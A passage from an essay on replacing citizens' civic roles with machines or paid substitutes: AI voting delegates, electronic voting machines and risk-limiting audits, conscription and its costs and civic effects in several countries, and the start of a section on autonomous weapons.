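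There is a stronger case that people have consented to a delegate than to a simulated respondent, because users choose their delegate, much as they would choose a lawyer. That choice matters only while users know roughly what the delegate is doing and can easily dismiss it. The low rate of corrections on Habermolt suggests that these conditions would be hard to maintain.

Forecasts also don't educate people. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that people form their preferences while governing, so a count of existing preferences misses something. In the British virtual assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 per cent before the discussions to 75 per cent afterwards. A perfect forecast of members' initial opinions would have missed that change. A more ambitious model might predict the later figure without any discussion, but the members would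 still hold their old opinions. A government that acted on the prediction would be following views its citizens did not yet have, and would have to defend the policy to people who had never heard the arguments for it.

The effect on the public's power to surprise those who govern is less clear. A government with perfect forecasts could hold referendums only on questions it was sure to win, and word each one to its advantage. It could also find out which groups would resist a policy and buy them off or intimidate them before they organised. But ministers who knew that a policy would lose them the next election might drop it at once, and citizens would get their way years sooner. Ministers already respond to opinion polls for this reason.

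Polls worry ministers because voters can remove ministers at the next election. If the forecast replaced the election, its authority would depend on a law that the government could try to change and on a model that somebody has to own and maintain. Citizens would have no separate vote to prove the model wrong. They could protest, but the government could reply that the forecast showed most people were content.

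Nobody could know whether the forecasts were still accurate without asking people to vote. A country that used delegates might ask 1,000 randomly chosen citizens to vote in person on each question, then compare their votes with their delegates' votes. If the delegates' mistakes favoured one side by ten points, this check would almost certainly detect it. It could easily miss a bias of one point, which is enough to reverse a close result.

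## Counting votes by hand after voting machines

Machines have counted votes for decades, but Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland all gave up their electronic voting machines between 2007 and 2009. All three had bought them from the same Dutch company, Nedap. The objection was that nobody could tell whether the machines had counted correctly, though no court or commission in these countries had found that they miscounted a national election.

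### The German judgment of 2009

About two million Germans in five states voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Each voter pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper and checked the choice on a small display. The machine stored the votes only in an electronic memory module and printed the totals at the end of the day.

Two voters asked the country's highest court to review the election. They complained that the public could not check whether the totals matched the keys people had pressed. The interior ministry had also refused to release the machines' test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

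The constitution contains no rule about counting machines. In its *German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009)*

, the court derived one from more general commitments, in roughly these steps:

1. In a democracy, an election transfers power from the people to parliament. Trust in that transfer has to be well founded, so voters must be able to satisfy themselves that it was lawful.
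2. In a republic, elections are the shared business of all citizens, so checking them is a task for citizens and not only for officials.
3. Under the rule of law, people must be able to see how the state exercises its power.
4. Every essential step of an election must therefore be open to public checking, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.
5. If a machine records and counts the votes, citizens must be able to check those steps reliably "without special expert knowledge".

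The Nedap machines failed this test. The display showed voters that the machine had registered a vote, but not what it had stored. A recount would only have reread the same memory. Official testing could not make up for this, and neither could publishing the software, which only specialists could have assessed. The court also thought machines needed stricter safeguards than paper. Falsifying paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program can affect every machine that runs it.

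The court allows exceptions to public checking, such as postal voting, which weakens it but lets more people vote. The judges found no comparable reason to excuse the machines. Machines can prevent spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but they can still do this while keeping a paper record. Speed did not justify them either, because nobody has a constitutional right to a result on election night, and German hand counts already produced provisional results within hours.

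The judges ruled that the use of these machines, and the regulation that permitted it, were unconstitutional. They let the election stand because there was no sign of a malfunction or tampering. The ruling still allowed machines that printed a record for the voter to check, or scanners that read paper ballots, provided that people could verify the result independently. German polling stations have nevertheless continued to count by hand.

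The court wanted the public's trust to be "well-founded", so the machines would have failed even if they had been widely seen as legitimate. A citizen can watch only one of the country's many thousands of polling stations, so even with paper ballots they rely on strangers. But these strangers need no qualifications, they support rival parties, and a large fraud would have to get past a great many of them. With the Nedap machines, everyone relied on the same few engineers and testers.

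### The Dutch and Irish reversals

Returning to hand counting was a bigger change for the Dutch. Most of them had voted by machine for over thirty years, according to *Committee to assess electronic voting* (2013), a notice from Kiesraad, the national electoral council. NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands* describes how computer experts founded a group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers in the summer of 2006. The campaigners argued that somebody with access to a machine could change how it counted, and that an eavesdropper could sometimes work out from a distance how a person was voting. Their work showed that ordinary people could not check the machines themselves.

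A Dutch government commission concluded in September 2007 that the machines were not transparent or verifiable enough. It preferred paper because results in a computer's memory are extremely hard to check, according to DutchNews' *Red pencils to return to polling stations* (2007). The next month parliament withdrew the rules for approving machines, which made it impossible to certify new ones, according to NDI's *Netherlands*. In 2013 another committee proposed that voters print their ballots and put them in a box, and that scanners count them. The Dutch never adopted the idea nationally and still voted with red pencils in the 2025 parliamentary election.

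Municipalities could easily relearn hand counting, even though thirty years is long enough for an institution to lose a skill. They needed paper, pencils and people who could sort and count. A country that had automated the work of its tax inspectors or air traffic controllers for that long would find it much harder to go back.

Ireland gave up its voting machines before using them nationwide. It tried them in a few constituencies in 2002 and then bought enough for the whole country. In 2006 the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, warned that Ireland would be a laughing stock "with our stupid oul pencils", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels*. By then, public concern had led to an independent commission, which advised against using the system until its hardware and software had changed.

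The government scrapped the project in April 2009 to avoid the cost of those changes. By May it had spent €54.4 million, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of Major ICT Projects*. The machines cost €41 million, and storage and transport cost another €3.2 million. One storage lease was due to run until 2029. A recycling firm later bought the machines for €70,000, less than €10 each, according to the Irish Examiner's *€55m e-voting machines sold for just €70,000*. The auditor still thought stopping was right, because the money already spent could not be recovered and continuing would have cost more.

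### How accurately people count

None of this means that people count better than machines. On election night they usually count worse.

The best evidence on counting accuracy comes from recounts. In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues examined two in Wisconsin, for a 2011 judicial election and the 2016 presidential election. They treated the recount as correct and measured error by adding up every change to each candidate's total in each small reporting area. The original count was wrong by 0.21 per cent in 2011 and 0.59 per cent in 2016. Most of the 2016 errors involved write-in votes, and without those the rates were 0.18 and 0.17 per cent. In the original counts, scanners counted paper ballots more accurately than people did.

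Many of the mistakes had little to do with how people read the ballots. In 2011 a data entry error left all of one city's votes out of the first tally, and adding them reversed the lead. In 2016 some scanners could not read ballots that voters had marked with the wrong kind of pen.

Other studies also favour machines. In New Hampshire elections between 1946 and 2002, first counts by scanner differed from recounts by 0.5 per cent and first counts by hand differed by 0.9 per cent, according to Karnopp, in *Is hand counting ballots less accurate and slower than scanning them*. Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) describes an experiment in which hand counts had errors of 0.5 to 1 per cent when one person read out votes while others marked tally sheets, and up to 2 per cent when people sorted ballots into stacks.

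Most Wisconsin counties did the 2016 recount by hand, so the researchers used one kind of hand count to judge another. Tired staff counting a long ballot by hand make more mistakes than a scanner, but a slow hand count of a single contest, with observers from each side, is still the standard for judging both.

The kind of error also matters, as it does with automated voting delegates. People's random misreadings largely cancel out, but if a faulty program gives 2 per cent of the leader's votes to the runner-up, a candidate who should have won by 51 per cent to 49 narrowly loses.

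Whether machines are cheaper than hand counting depends on how many votes each ballot contains. Germans cast two votes in a federal election, so 50,000 ballots contain 100,000 votes to count. The same number of American ballots with 30 contests each would contain 1.5 million. Germany tried mechanical voting machines in the 1960s, but they were never widely adopted because buying, moving and storing them cost too much for the little time they saved. In Wisconsin, the 2016 recount of the presidential contest alone took about two weeks and cost roughly $2 million, or 67 cents a ballot. It changed Donald Trump's lead by 131 votes out of almost three million.

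### American campaigns for full hand counts

Calls for hand counts in the United States grew after Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found no support for the suspicion behind these calls, that votes had been miscounted.

In Shasta County, California, the governing board voted to count all votes by hand from November 2023. The official in charge wrote a plan of more than 80 pages and held two mock elections, according to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*. The state then banned full hand counts in all but very small elections. In Fairbanks, Alaska, a measure on the October 2026 ballot proposed to bar machines from official borough counts, according to Gilchrist's *Fairbanks borough voters to consider hand count, date change in October municipal* (2026).

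In the latest court case, filed a week before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Republican Party of Potter County, Texas, asked a federal court to require a hand count of every ballot in the state before officials certified the results. According to Votebeat's *A Republican group in Texas has sued to require that all ballots* (2026), the party argued that outsiders might be able to manipulate the machines, but it offered no proof and did not allege that any past result was wrong. Texas already counts a portion of its paper ballots by hand as a check.

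Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk dismissed the case on 24 November because the plaintiffs had shown no injury of their own, so the court never decided whether Texas needs a hand count. He called the hacking claims "speculation layered on speculation", as quoted by Rivas (2026) in *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*. The party said the next day that it was reviewing the order with its lawyers, according to The Dispute Index's *Texas GOP hand count lawsuit dismissed by Judge Kacsmaryk* (2026).

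The German voters won, although they had no proof of a wrong result either. German law let them challenge the way the state ran the election without showing that it had harmed them personally. The machines they challenged also left nothing to recount. The court's main objection does not apply where voters mark paper ballots that people can count again.

### Checking a machine with a few dozen ballots

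A risk-limiting audit lets machines do the counting and has people check enough of the paper to catch a wrong winner. The most efficient kind, a ballot-comparison audit, works like this:

1. The scanners record how they read each ballot, in a way that lets staff find the matching piece of paper.
2. Officials commit to these records and check that they add up to the announced result.
3. They choose ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start the selection.
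4. People read the chosen ballots and compare them with the machine's records.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit stops. If not, they draw more ballots, and they continue to a full hand count if necessary.

The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. With a limit of 5 per cent, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting a wrong winner. (This does not mean that the announced winner has a 95 per cent chance of being the right one.) The margin, *m*, is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots. If the people checking find no errors, they need to examine approximately

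*n* ≈ 2.08 × ln(1/α) / *m*

ballots. For a limit of 5 per cent and a margin of 10 points, this gives 2.08 × 3.00 / 0.10, or about 63.

The sample can be this small because a false 10-point lead would require many misread ballots. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, by taking one from the loser and giving it to the winner, so the machine must have misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots. If it misread exactly 5 per cent, the chance that 59 ballots drawn at random would include none of the errors is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. The formula gives a slightly larger sample because it uses a method that copes better when errors do turn up. The size of the electorate does not affect the calculation, provided that the ballots are drawn at random, because the chance of finding an error depends on the share of ballots misread.

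An error that favoured the winner means more checking:

| Margin | No errors | One blank ballot read as a vote for the winner | One vote for the loser read as a vote for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 76 | 131 |
| 1 point | 620 | 760 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 point | 6,200 | 7,600 | 13,000 |

(These are approximate numbers of ballots for a 5 per cent risk limit.)

Wisconsin's 2016 recount covered nearly three million ballots. At the state's margin of 0.76 points, an audit that found no errors would have needed to check about 820. Wisconsin could not have run such an audit everywhere, because it lacked a record of how its machines had read each ballot. An audit that uses only the paper ballots must check many more at the same margin. It needs about 600 on average when the margin is 10 points and 60,000 when it is 1 point, so a full count may be simpler in a very close race.

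The audit's guarantee holds only if the paper ballots are a reliable record of the votes. Voters must have marked the ballots themselves or checked what a machine printed, and officials must have kept every ballot safe and added none. If someone has swapped a box of ballots, the audit may confirm the wrong winner. The ballots must also be drawn randomly and unpredictably, and the people reading them must read them correctly. The Nedap machines could not have been audited this way because they produced no paper ballots.

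What people find in such an audit can force a full count and overturn the result, so their role is more than nominal. Sampled human review of AI decisions uses the same idea. It is unclear whether a sample alone would satisfy the German court, which required reliable checking without technical knowledge and did not consider sampling of this kind. Anyone can watch an official draw a ballot and read it, but knowing that 63 ballots are enough takes some statistics. A state could meet this objection by letting voters demand a full hand count, though that would bring back some of the cost.

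### What makes people trust the count

Survey experiments suggest that people care more about how officials check an election than about the discrepancies they find. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans. They told one group only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Other groups also learned that an audit had confirmed the result, in some cases with a discrepancy of 0.02 or 1 per cent. Audits with a typical number of errors raised confidence slightly, if at all. In a second experiment, which varied several features of an audit at once, who conducted the audit and how they announced the results mattered more than how many discrepancies they found.

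Seeing information about an audit seems to raise people's confidence in elections. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment in which some people saw a graphic about a real audit and others saw one about recycling. The audit graphics raised confidence whether they explained the process, the results or both. But the effect seemed to be limited to elections in the place audited, so a good audit in one county may do little for trust in elections in another.

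Both experiments measure reactions to a description, and watching neighbours count ballots in a school hall might be more convincing. A full hand count also takes longer, and delay can make people suspicious, though that problem may be easy to reduce. In an experiment with 10,000 Americans, a short message from election officials helped to maintain trust when results were late, according to UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication*.

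Whether their party won probably affects voters' trust in elections more than how the ballots are counted. Democrats became much more trusting of elections than Republicans after Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and on the eve of the 2022 midterms the gap was 17 percentage points, according to the Yankelovich Center's *After The 2022 Midterms Do Americans Trust Elections*. A county that pays for a hand count could easily fail to win over the losing side.

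If people judge an audit mainly by its procedure, officials could also reassure them with one that is too small. Suppose officials roll the dice in public, check 63 ballots, find no errors and announce that the result is sound. They would be right to stop there if the margin were 10 points, but at a margin of 1 point the same check could miss a wrong winner almost three times in four, and most people watching would not know that the sample was too small.

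## Conscription and citizen militias

Counting ballots by hand takes up a few evenings. Conscription takes months or years, and in wartime it can kill the people who serve.

Under universal conscription, everyone fit in an age group must serve, although most countries apply the rule only to men. Under a selective draft, the state calls up only some of those who are liable. Denmark picks them by lottery, while American draft boards before 1969 granted deferments that favoured students. Under a militia system, such as Switzerland's, the state trains citizens for a few months, sends them home and calls them back for regular exercises. People in civilian service work in places such as hospitals and care homes, usually because they object to bearing arms.

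Calling an army of paid volunteers the cheaper substitute may seem odd, because politicians often defend conscription as a way to save money.

### Why conscripts look cheap

A conscript's pay, like a juror's fee, is a poor measure of the cost to society. *Conscription* (Poutvaara and Wagener, 2007) describes the draft as a tax collected as work instead of money. The size of the tax depends on the pay at which each conscript would have volunteered, which covers lost earnings and any dislike of army life.

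Suppose an army needs 10,000 soldiers for a year. It can pay conscripts €10,000 each, although they would have earned €30,000 on average in civilian jobs. To attract enough volunteers, it must offer €32,000 each, but those volunteers would have earned only €24,000 on average, because people with better prospects don't enlist. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, which in this example costs society 20 cents for every euro raised.

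| | Conscripts | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, from the defence budget | €100m | €320m |
| Civilian work lost | €300m | €240m |
| Harm done by raising the taxes | €20m | €64m |
| Cost to society (last two rows) | €320m | €304m |

Conscription saves the budget €220 million but costs society €16 million more than a volunteer army. The difference in cost to society grows when training time is included. If training takes four months, a conscript who serves for a year gives the army eight useful months, while a volunteer who stays for four years gives it 44. To have 10,000 trained soldiers at all times, the army needs 15,000 conscripts or about 10,900 volunteers. The cost to society is then €480 million with conscripts and €332 million with volunteers.

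Real estimates show a similar pattern. Poutvaara and Wagener cite one that put the cost of Belgium's former draft at twice its cost to the budget. ifo Institute's *Economic Costs of Reintroducing Conscription or a Compulsory Social Year* (2024) modelled what would happen in Germany if the army recruited the same number of people by compulsion or by pay:

| Share of each age group serving for a year | Fall in private consumption with conscription | Fall with paid volunteers |
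|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in Sweden) | €4bn | €3bn |
| 25% (as in Germany's old system) | €20bn | €14bn |
| 100% (a compulsory social year) | €79bn | €56bn |

DBwV's *Schreiben an BM Pistorius*, a letter to the German defence minister, cites another ifo figure, that drafting about 195,000 people a year would cut national income by €17.1 billion. That is roughly €88,000 per conscript, far more than most 18-year-olds could earn in a year. One reason is that service also disrupts education and delays careers. Poutvaara and Wagener cite research finding that Dutch conscripts of the 1980s and early 1990s lost up to 5 per cent of their lifetime earnings.

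People also go to great lengths to avoid being called up, and budgets don't include these efforts. During the Vietnam War, some Americans enrolled in college or married in a hurry. Others may have tried to look unfit. The army rejected men with serious criminal records, and Kuziemko, in *"Dodging Up" to College or "Dodging Down" to Jail*, found that Black and poorer men reported more delinquency six months after drawing a number likely to be called in the 1969 draft lottery. The economist Casey Mulligan argues that avoidance is one reason the social costs of wars may have been underestimated.

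The burden falls on few people. In ifo's 5 per cent scenario, conscripts' consumption drops by 2.7 per cent and everyone else's hardly changes, whereas taxes for a volunteer army would spread the cost across society. In a later survey, Poutvaara and Wagener argue that this explains the draft's political appeal, since most voters are too old to serve but benefit from lower taxes. They concede that the evidence on how people vote is mixed.

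The economic case against conscription is weaker in a large war. As an army grows, it has to offer ever higher wages, and the taxes to pay them may do more harm than a draft would. Poutvaara and Wagener accept this. In a war for national survival, a country may not be able to afford wages that attract enough people. Conscription also leaves a country with a reserve of former soldiers. Poutvaara and Wagener would rather pay volunteers to train as reservists, and they doubt that former conscripts remember enough to be useful. That doubt is fair for people who served for six months a decade ago, but less so for a militia that trains every year.

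### Whether a draft restrains governments

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that ordinary people would be slow to agree to wars because they would bear the costs. A draft is supposed to restore that caution where a professional army has removed it. For this to work, people at risk of being drafted must turn against a war, and their opposition must be strong enough to change what their leaders do. (Conscripts may also be less willing than professionals to fire on their own compatriots.)

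There is good evidence that a draft reduces public support for war. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, asked Americans whether a war would be worth fighting and varied whether the army would use conscripts. Conscription reduced support, largely because people thought about what it would mean for them. In a later experiment, *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (Kriner and Shen, 2016) described an imaginary crisis in which American troops might have to defend South Korea. Bringing back the draft lowered support among Democrats but not among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was smaller if they learned that a draft would share the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor.

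Nobody in these surveys was in danger of being called up, unlike the millions of young Americans subject to the draft lottery of 1 December 1969. On national television, officials drew capsules containing the 366 possible birth dates, and each date's place in the draw set the order in which men born on it would be drafted. The army called men with numbers up to 195. It later reached number 125 for those in the 1970 lottery and 95 for those in the 1971 lottery.

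A lottery solves a problem that spoils most research on soldiers. Volunteers may be more patriotic than other people before they join, and men who fail the medical are less healthy, so comparing either group with everyone else says little about the army's effect. A lottery number has nothing to do with a man's views, health or family. With enough men, those with low and high numbers will be alike on average in every other respect, so any later difference between them is due to the number. (In 1969 the officials mixed the capsules badly, but Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), who review studies of the lottery, report that this seems to have had no material effect on research into opinions.)

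*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker 2011) used a survey that interviewed high-school seniors in 1965 and again in 1973. Among 260 men, those with low draft lottery numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote for the Democrat George McGovern in 1972. The effects appeared only among men who had been heading for college in 1965. Deferments had protected many of them before the lottery, so it changed their prospects suddenly. In 1997, the men's views of the Vietnam War still differed by lottery number, though most other effects had faded.

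Other studies, which used small samples of students, are less clear. Researchers often cite a 2009 paper by Daniel Bergan as evidence that draft risk turned students against the war. But Green and Hyman-Metzger's review, in its entry for Bergan and an earlier study, covering 141 students at the University of Virginia, reports that men with safe numbers were somewhat more likely to favour withdrawal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of 493 students in Illinois found that men at risk were keener on a rapid withdrawal, while one at Northwestern University found the reverse.

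Any effect the Vietnam draft lotteries had on men's political attitudes had largely faded by old age. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, surveyed men who had been subject to the lotteries in 2014–2016 and found no appreciable effect on their attitudes. Voter records also showed no difference in turnout or party registration.

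Politicians respond to the same incentives when their families are at risk. During four twentieth-century American wars, members of Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of the same age.

The most direct sign of pressure on a government during the Vietnam War is where the Americans killed there came from. Atkinson and colleagues found that under the old system of local selection, deaths were 32 per cent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in closely fought ones. The draft lottery made it impossible to shield valuable voters in this way. Afterwards the rates became equal, and total American casualties fell sharply as the military changed its strategy. President Nixon was already withdrawing troops, so the lottery may have had little to do with the fall in total deaths, but the equal rates are harder to explain without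 it.

### Why studies of many countries disagree

*Drafting restraint* (Margulies 2024) tested whether conscription restrains leaders from starting conflicts, using data on 177 states between 1816 and 2011. It counted how often each state began a dispute in which it threatened, displayed or used force, and found that conscription had no restraining effect. For the United States in 2011, the estimated chance of starting a dispute involving the use of force was 22 per cent with volunteers and 24.5 per cent with conscripts, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. Among democracies, those with conscripts started, if anything, slightly more disputes of all kinds.

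Earlier studies had found that conscription made conflict more likely, less likely or neither. Margulies gives several reasons for this.

The studies count different things. One that found fewer wars looked at pairs of countries, and war was less likely when both used conscription. That looks like deterrence, since each side can see that the other could fight a long war. If governments were cautious because they worried about their own voters, they should be cautious against every opponent, including those with volunteer armies.

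Most studies also treat conscription as a yes-or-no matter. Denmark counts as a conscript country although it conscripted only 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. Even during the Vietnam War, more than 57 per cent of eligible American men legally avoided service. A draft that threatens few families, or mainly families with little influence, gives leaders little to fear. Margulies therefore also measured the share of the population under arms. Conscript armies became less likely than volunteer armies to start violent disputes once they reached about 4 per cent of the population. However, the average share under arms is below 1 per cent, and almost no country has kept a volunteer army as large as 4 per cent. The restraining effect, if it exists, therefore appears at a size that hardly any country reaches in peacetime.

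Hostile neighbours also make a country more likely both to draft its young people and to fight, as in Israel. Conscription will therefore be associated with war even if it makes leaders slightly more cautious. Researchers can't randomly assign recruitment systems to countries, and statistical controls can only partly make up for that.

Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* offers a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. In its model, conscription produces more war than a volunteer army does where leaders need only weak support to start one, and less where they need strong support. A plausible intuition is that a draft leaves some people with little to lose from a war and others with a great deal, whereas taxes for volunteers spread the cost more evenly. Under a draft, a dictator may need support only from those with little to lose.

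Research on casualties is just as divided, with some studies finding more deaths in conscript armies, some finding fewer and some finding no difference. Leaders may be more careful with conscripts, whose parents never agreed to the risk, but conscripts have less training and so may be more likely to die in the same battle. Leaders also have a reason to be careful with volunteers, who are expensive to train and replace.

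### What service does to those who serve

Politicians who want conscription back often say it would bring young people together and teach them to value their country. If this were true, conscripts should trust the state more than similar people who never had to serve.

*Military Culture and Institutional Trust* (Bove, Di Leo and Giani, 2022) compared men in 15 European countries who were born just early enough to be liable for conscription with men born just too late. The men who were liable trusted parliament, parties, politicians and the courts less, by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the survey's ten-point scale. Women of the same ages showed no such difference, so a general change in each country is an unlikely explanation. Bove and colleagues think that military life gives recruits uniform values and teaches them to put the army above civilian politics.

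Another possible reason is that the last men called up may have resented knowing that others a year or two younger had escaped. If so, the study partly measures this resentment, which would not apply to a draft that continued. The study also leaves out university graduates, because many of them could postpone their service.

Denmark's lottery avoids the first of these problems because it allows a comparison of men who were liable in the same year. For *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026) had interviewers telephone 1,101 men 15 years after the men drew their numbers in early 2000. Conscription had no detectable effect on the men's attachment to Denmark, their willingness to serve society or their trust in other people. The estimate for trust in institutions was slightly negative, as Bove and colleagues would predict, but the sample was too small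 to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Drawing a low number in the conscription lottery raised men's interest in politics by 0.17 standard deviations. About 70 per cent of the men with low numbers completed their service, and 22 per cent of the others volunteered, so the lottery changed whether a man served in only about half of cases. The effect of serving should therefore be about twice as large, and Jakobsen and Serritzlew estimate it at 0.38 standard deviations.

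The researchers tested ten outcomes, and a few could show a difference by chance. The result for political interest remains statistically significant after a correction for this, but only just. Military service also seems, if anything, to have made Danish men slightly less supportive of rules. Conscripted men put less value on obedience in children, and 61 per cent of them thought society works best with significant rules to prevent disorder, compared with 69 per cent of the others.

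Danish conscription is fairly gentle, and harsher systems may have different effects. Conscription made men less likely to commit crimes in Denmark but more likely to in Argentina, which also used a lottery. Argentine conscripts also developed more sexist attitudes but a stronger sense of national identity. Conscription evidently doesn't affect character the same way everywhere, so governments cannot assume that a new scheme will turn out as well as Denmark's.

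The effect on earnings also depends on time and place. In the early 1980s, white Vietnam veterans earned about 15 per cent less than comparable men who had not served. Later studies suggest this penalty faded.

The best evidence that conscription brings people together comes from Vietnam-era America. Green and Hyman-Metzger's *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* found that white men whose numbers came up went on to have less negative attitudes towards Black people and towards policies meant to help them. The effect appeared only among men born from 1950 to 1952, who were also the only ones whose lottery numbers had much influence on whether they served. That suggests serving alongside Black soldiers changed their attitudes. But the effect seems to have weakened with time, and it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance once the analysis adjusts for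 all 28 outcomes the researchers had planned to examine.

### From mass armies to volunteers and back

Richard Nixon promised to end the draft when he ran for president in 1968. A commission he appointed, whose members included the economist Milton Friedman, recommended an all-volunteer force in 1970, partly because it considered conscription a hidden tax on young men. The president's power to draft people expired on 30 June 1973, and Congress has not restored it. The government still keeps a register of young men in case it needs them.

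Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, but most of Europe kept it for another generation. The other countries that Bove and colleagues studied all ended it in 1995 or later, starting with Belgium and the Netherlands. Much of central and eastern Europe followed between 2004 and 2009, and Germany suspended its draft in 2011.

*Why reintroducing military conscription in Europe would be counterproductive* (2022), an article by Bove and colleagues, explains that a mass army had seemed worth its high cost because it deterred a Soviet invasion and tied citizens to the state. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the first reason. Governments now wanted small, well-equipped forces for missions abroad, and voters would not have accepted sending conscripts on those missions. The civic reason remained, but none of these countries kept conscription.

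Several European countries restored or expanded conscription when the military threat returned. Lithuania restored it in 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea, and Sweden reactivated it in 2017. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Latvia brought it back, and Denmark lengthened its service and added women to the draft lottery. Sweden selects only a small share of each age group.

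France shows how much weaker the civic argument is on its own. In his 2017 presidential campaign, Emmanuel Macron promised universal national service to promote civic duty and national unity, but it never became compulsory for everyone. In November 2025 he announced a voluntary ten-month military service, this time in response to the threat from Russia.

### Switzerland's votes of 2013 and 2025

Switzerland kept its militia throughout. Swiss men must serve if they are fit, and women may volunteer. Most soldiers do 18 weeks of basic training and then a three-week course in each of several years, for a total of about 245 days. Professionals make up only a small part of the army. Men who refuse to bear arms for reasons of conscience can do civilian service, which lasts one and a half times as long. Men who do neither usually pay an extra tax of 3 per cent of their income.

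More of the system's cost is visible than in most drafts. During refresher courses, an insurance scheme funded by contributions from wages generally pays employees 80 per cent of their normal earnings, so most of the cost of their lost work is recorded in accounts.

On 22 September 2013 the Swiss voted on a proposal to replace compulsory service with a voluntary militia. The Group for a Switzerland without an Army, a pacifist organisation, had collected the signatures. Supporters argued that a country surrounded by friendly neighbours did not need such a large army, and that the duty disrupted young men's careers. The government replied that too few suitable people would volunteer. Defenders of the militia also made the civic argument that an army of part-time soldiers stays close to the people. About 73 per cent voted to keep the obligation, with a majority in every canton.

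The proposal of 30 November 2025 would instead have widened the duty to serve. Every Swiss citizen, women included, would have had to serve the community or the environment in the army, civil protection or another recognised form. The organisers argued mainly on civic grounds, saying they wanted to strengthen social cohesion and treat women and men equally, and they pointed to needs such as care and disaster relief. The government objected that the plan would call up about twice as many people as the army and civil protection required, and would roughly double the cost of compensating people for lost earnings. It would also have taken workers out of their jobs to do tasks for which they might have no training. Some opponents on the left added that women already did most of the country's unpaid care. Around 84 per cent of voters rejected the proposal, and every canton again voted against.

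The Swiss therefore voted against both abolishing the duty and extending it. Russia's invasion had made defence more urgent by 2025, but the plan would have supplied many more people than the armed forces wanted. The results also fit Poutvaara and Wagener's theory. In 2013 most voters were women or older men, who could keep the militia with little burden on themselves. The 2025 plan would have required young women to serve and everyone with a job to pay higher contributions. Two votes are not enough to tell how far self-interest influenced people. But only one voter in six supported the new obligation when the case for it rested mostly on the civic argument.

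### Germany's service law

Before 2022, German politicians who wanted conscription back often talked about social cohesion. The law that parliament passed on 5 December 2025, by 323 votes to 272, focuses on troop numbers. Germany has just over 180,000 soldiers and wants 260,000 by 2035, along with a much larger reserve. The law creates no civilian duty for people the army does not need.

It took effect on 1 January 2026 and works in stages:

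1. The armed forces write to everyone who turns 18. Men must fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and their interest in serving, while women may ignore it, because the constitution allows compulsory military service only for men.
2. Men born in 2008 or later must attend a medical examination when summoned.
3. Those who want to serve can volunteer, for pay of about €2,600 a month before tax.
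4. If too few volunteer or the threat grows, parliament can pass another law to make service compulsory. If more men are available than the army needs, a lottery may decide who goes.

Germany is offering pay to attract volunteers, the method that ifo found cheaper, before it resorts to conscription. The threat of a draft may also persuade some people to volunteer while they can still choose their terms.

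The first results are mixed. By June 2026 applications to the armed forces had risen considerably and most recipients had answered the questionnaire, though some men faced fines for not replying, according to ntv's *Deutlich mehr Bewerbungen bei der Bundeswehr* (2026). Ferstl (2026), in *Der freiwillige Wehrdienst ist bei den jungen Deutschen out*, reported that the army had contacted about 300,000 young people since January and that few had signed up. Both reports can be true, because applications can rise quickly from a low level and still leave the army well short of its target, and many applicants never enlist.

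ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reported in September that the armed forces had begun summoning hundreds of young men to compulsory medical examinations under the law, including men who had said they were not interested in serving. The examinations are to become general from July 2027. To find the men, the armed forces' personnel office automatically retrieves their details from local population registers, according to the Bundestag's *Bundeswehr erfasst Daten von Wehrpflichtige automatisiert* (2026). In November the Left party, which opposes conscription, formally questioned the government about how it was applying the law, according to the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des Wehrdienst-Modernisierungsgesetzes* (2026).

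The government also wants the armed forces to be able to call up reservists compulsorily. Hausding (2026), in *Reservistendienst in der Bundeswehr soll neu geregelt werden*, describes the bill, which is due for its first reading on 15 October. An army can train former soldiers much faster than new recruits, so the military case is strong. But many reservists volunteered, and the bill would make part of their voluntary service compulsory.

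## Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons

Soldiers, whether conscripts or volunteers, can refuse an order, and this is one of the oldest limits on rulers' power. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one, may be unable to refuse. If such weapons replaced most soldiers, fewer soldiers would die, but rulers would also escape that limit.

A ruler cannot close a parliament or clear a square alone. Other people have to pass on the order, drive the trucks and fire the rifles. Most of them have friends and relatives among the public, and will have to live alongside them afterwards. If enough of them refuse, the order fails. The military is "the ultimate arbiter of regime survival", according to an essay republished by Saylor Academy that draws on forty mass protests against dictators between 1946 and 2014.

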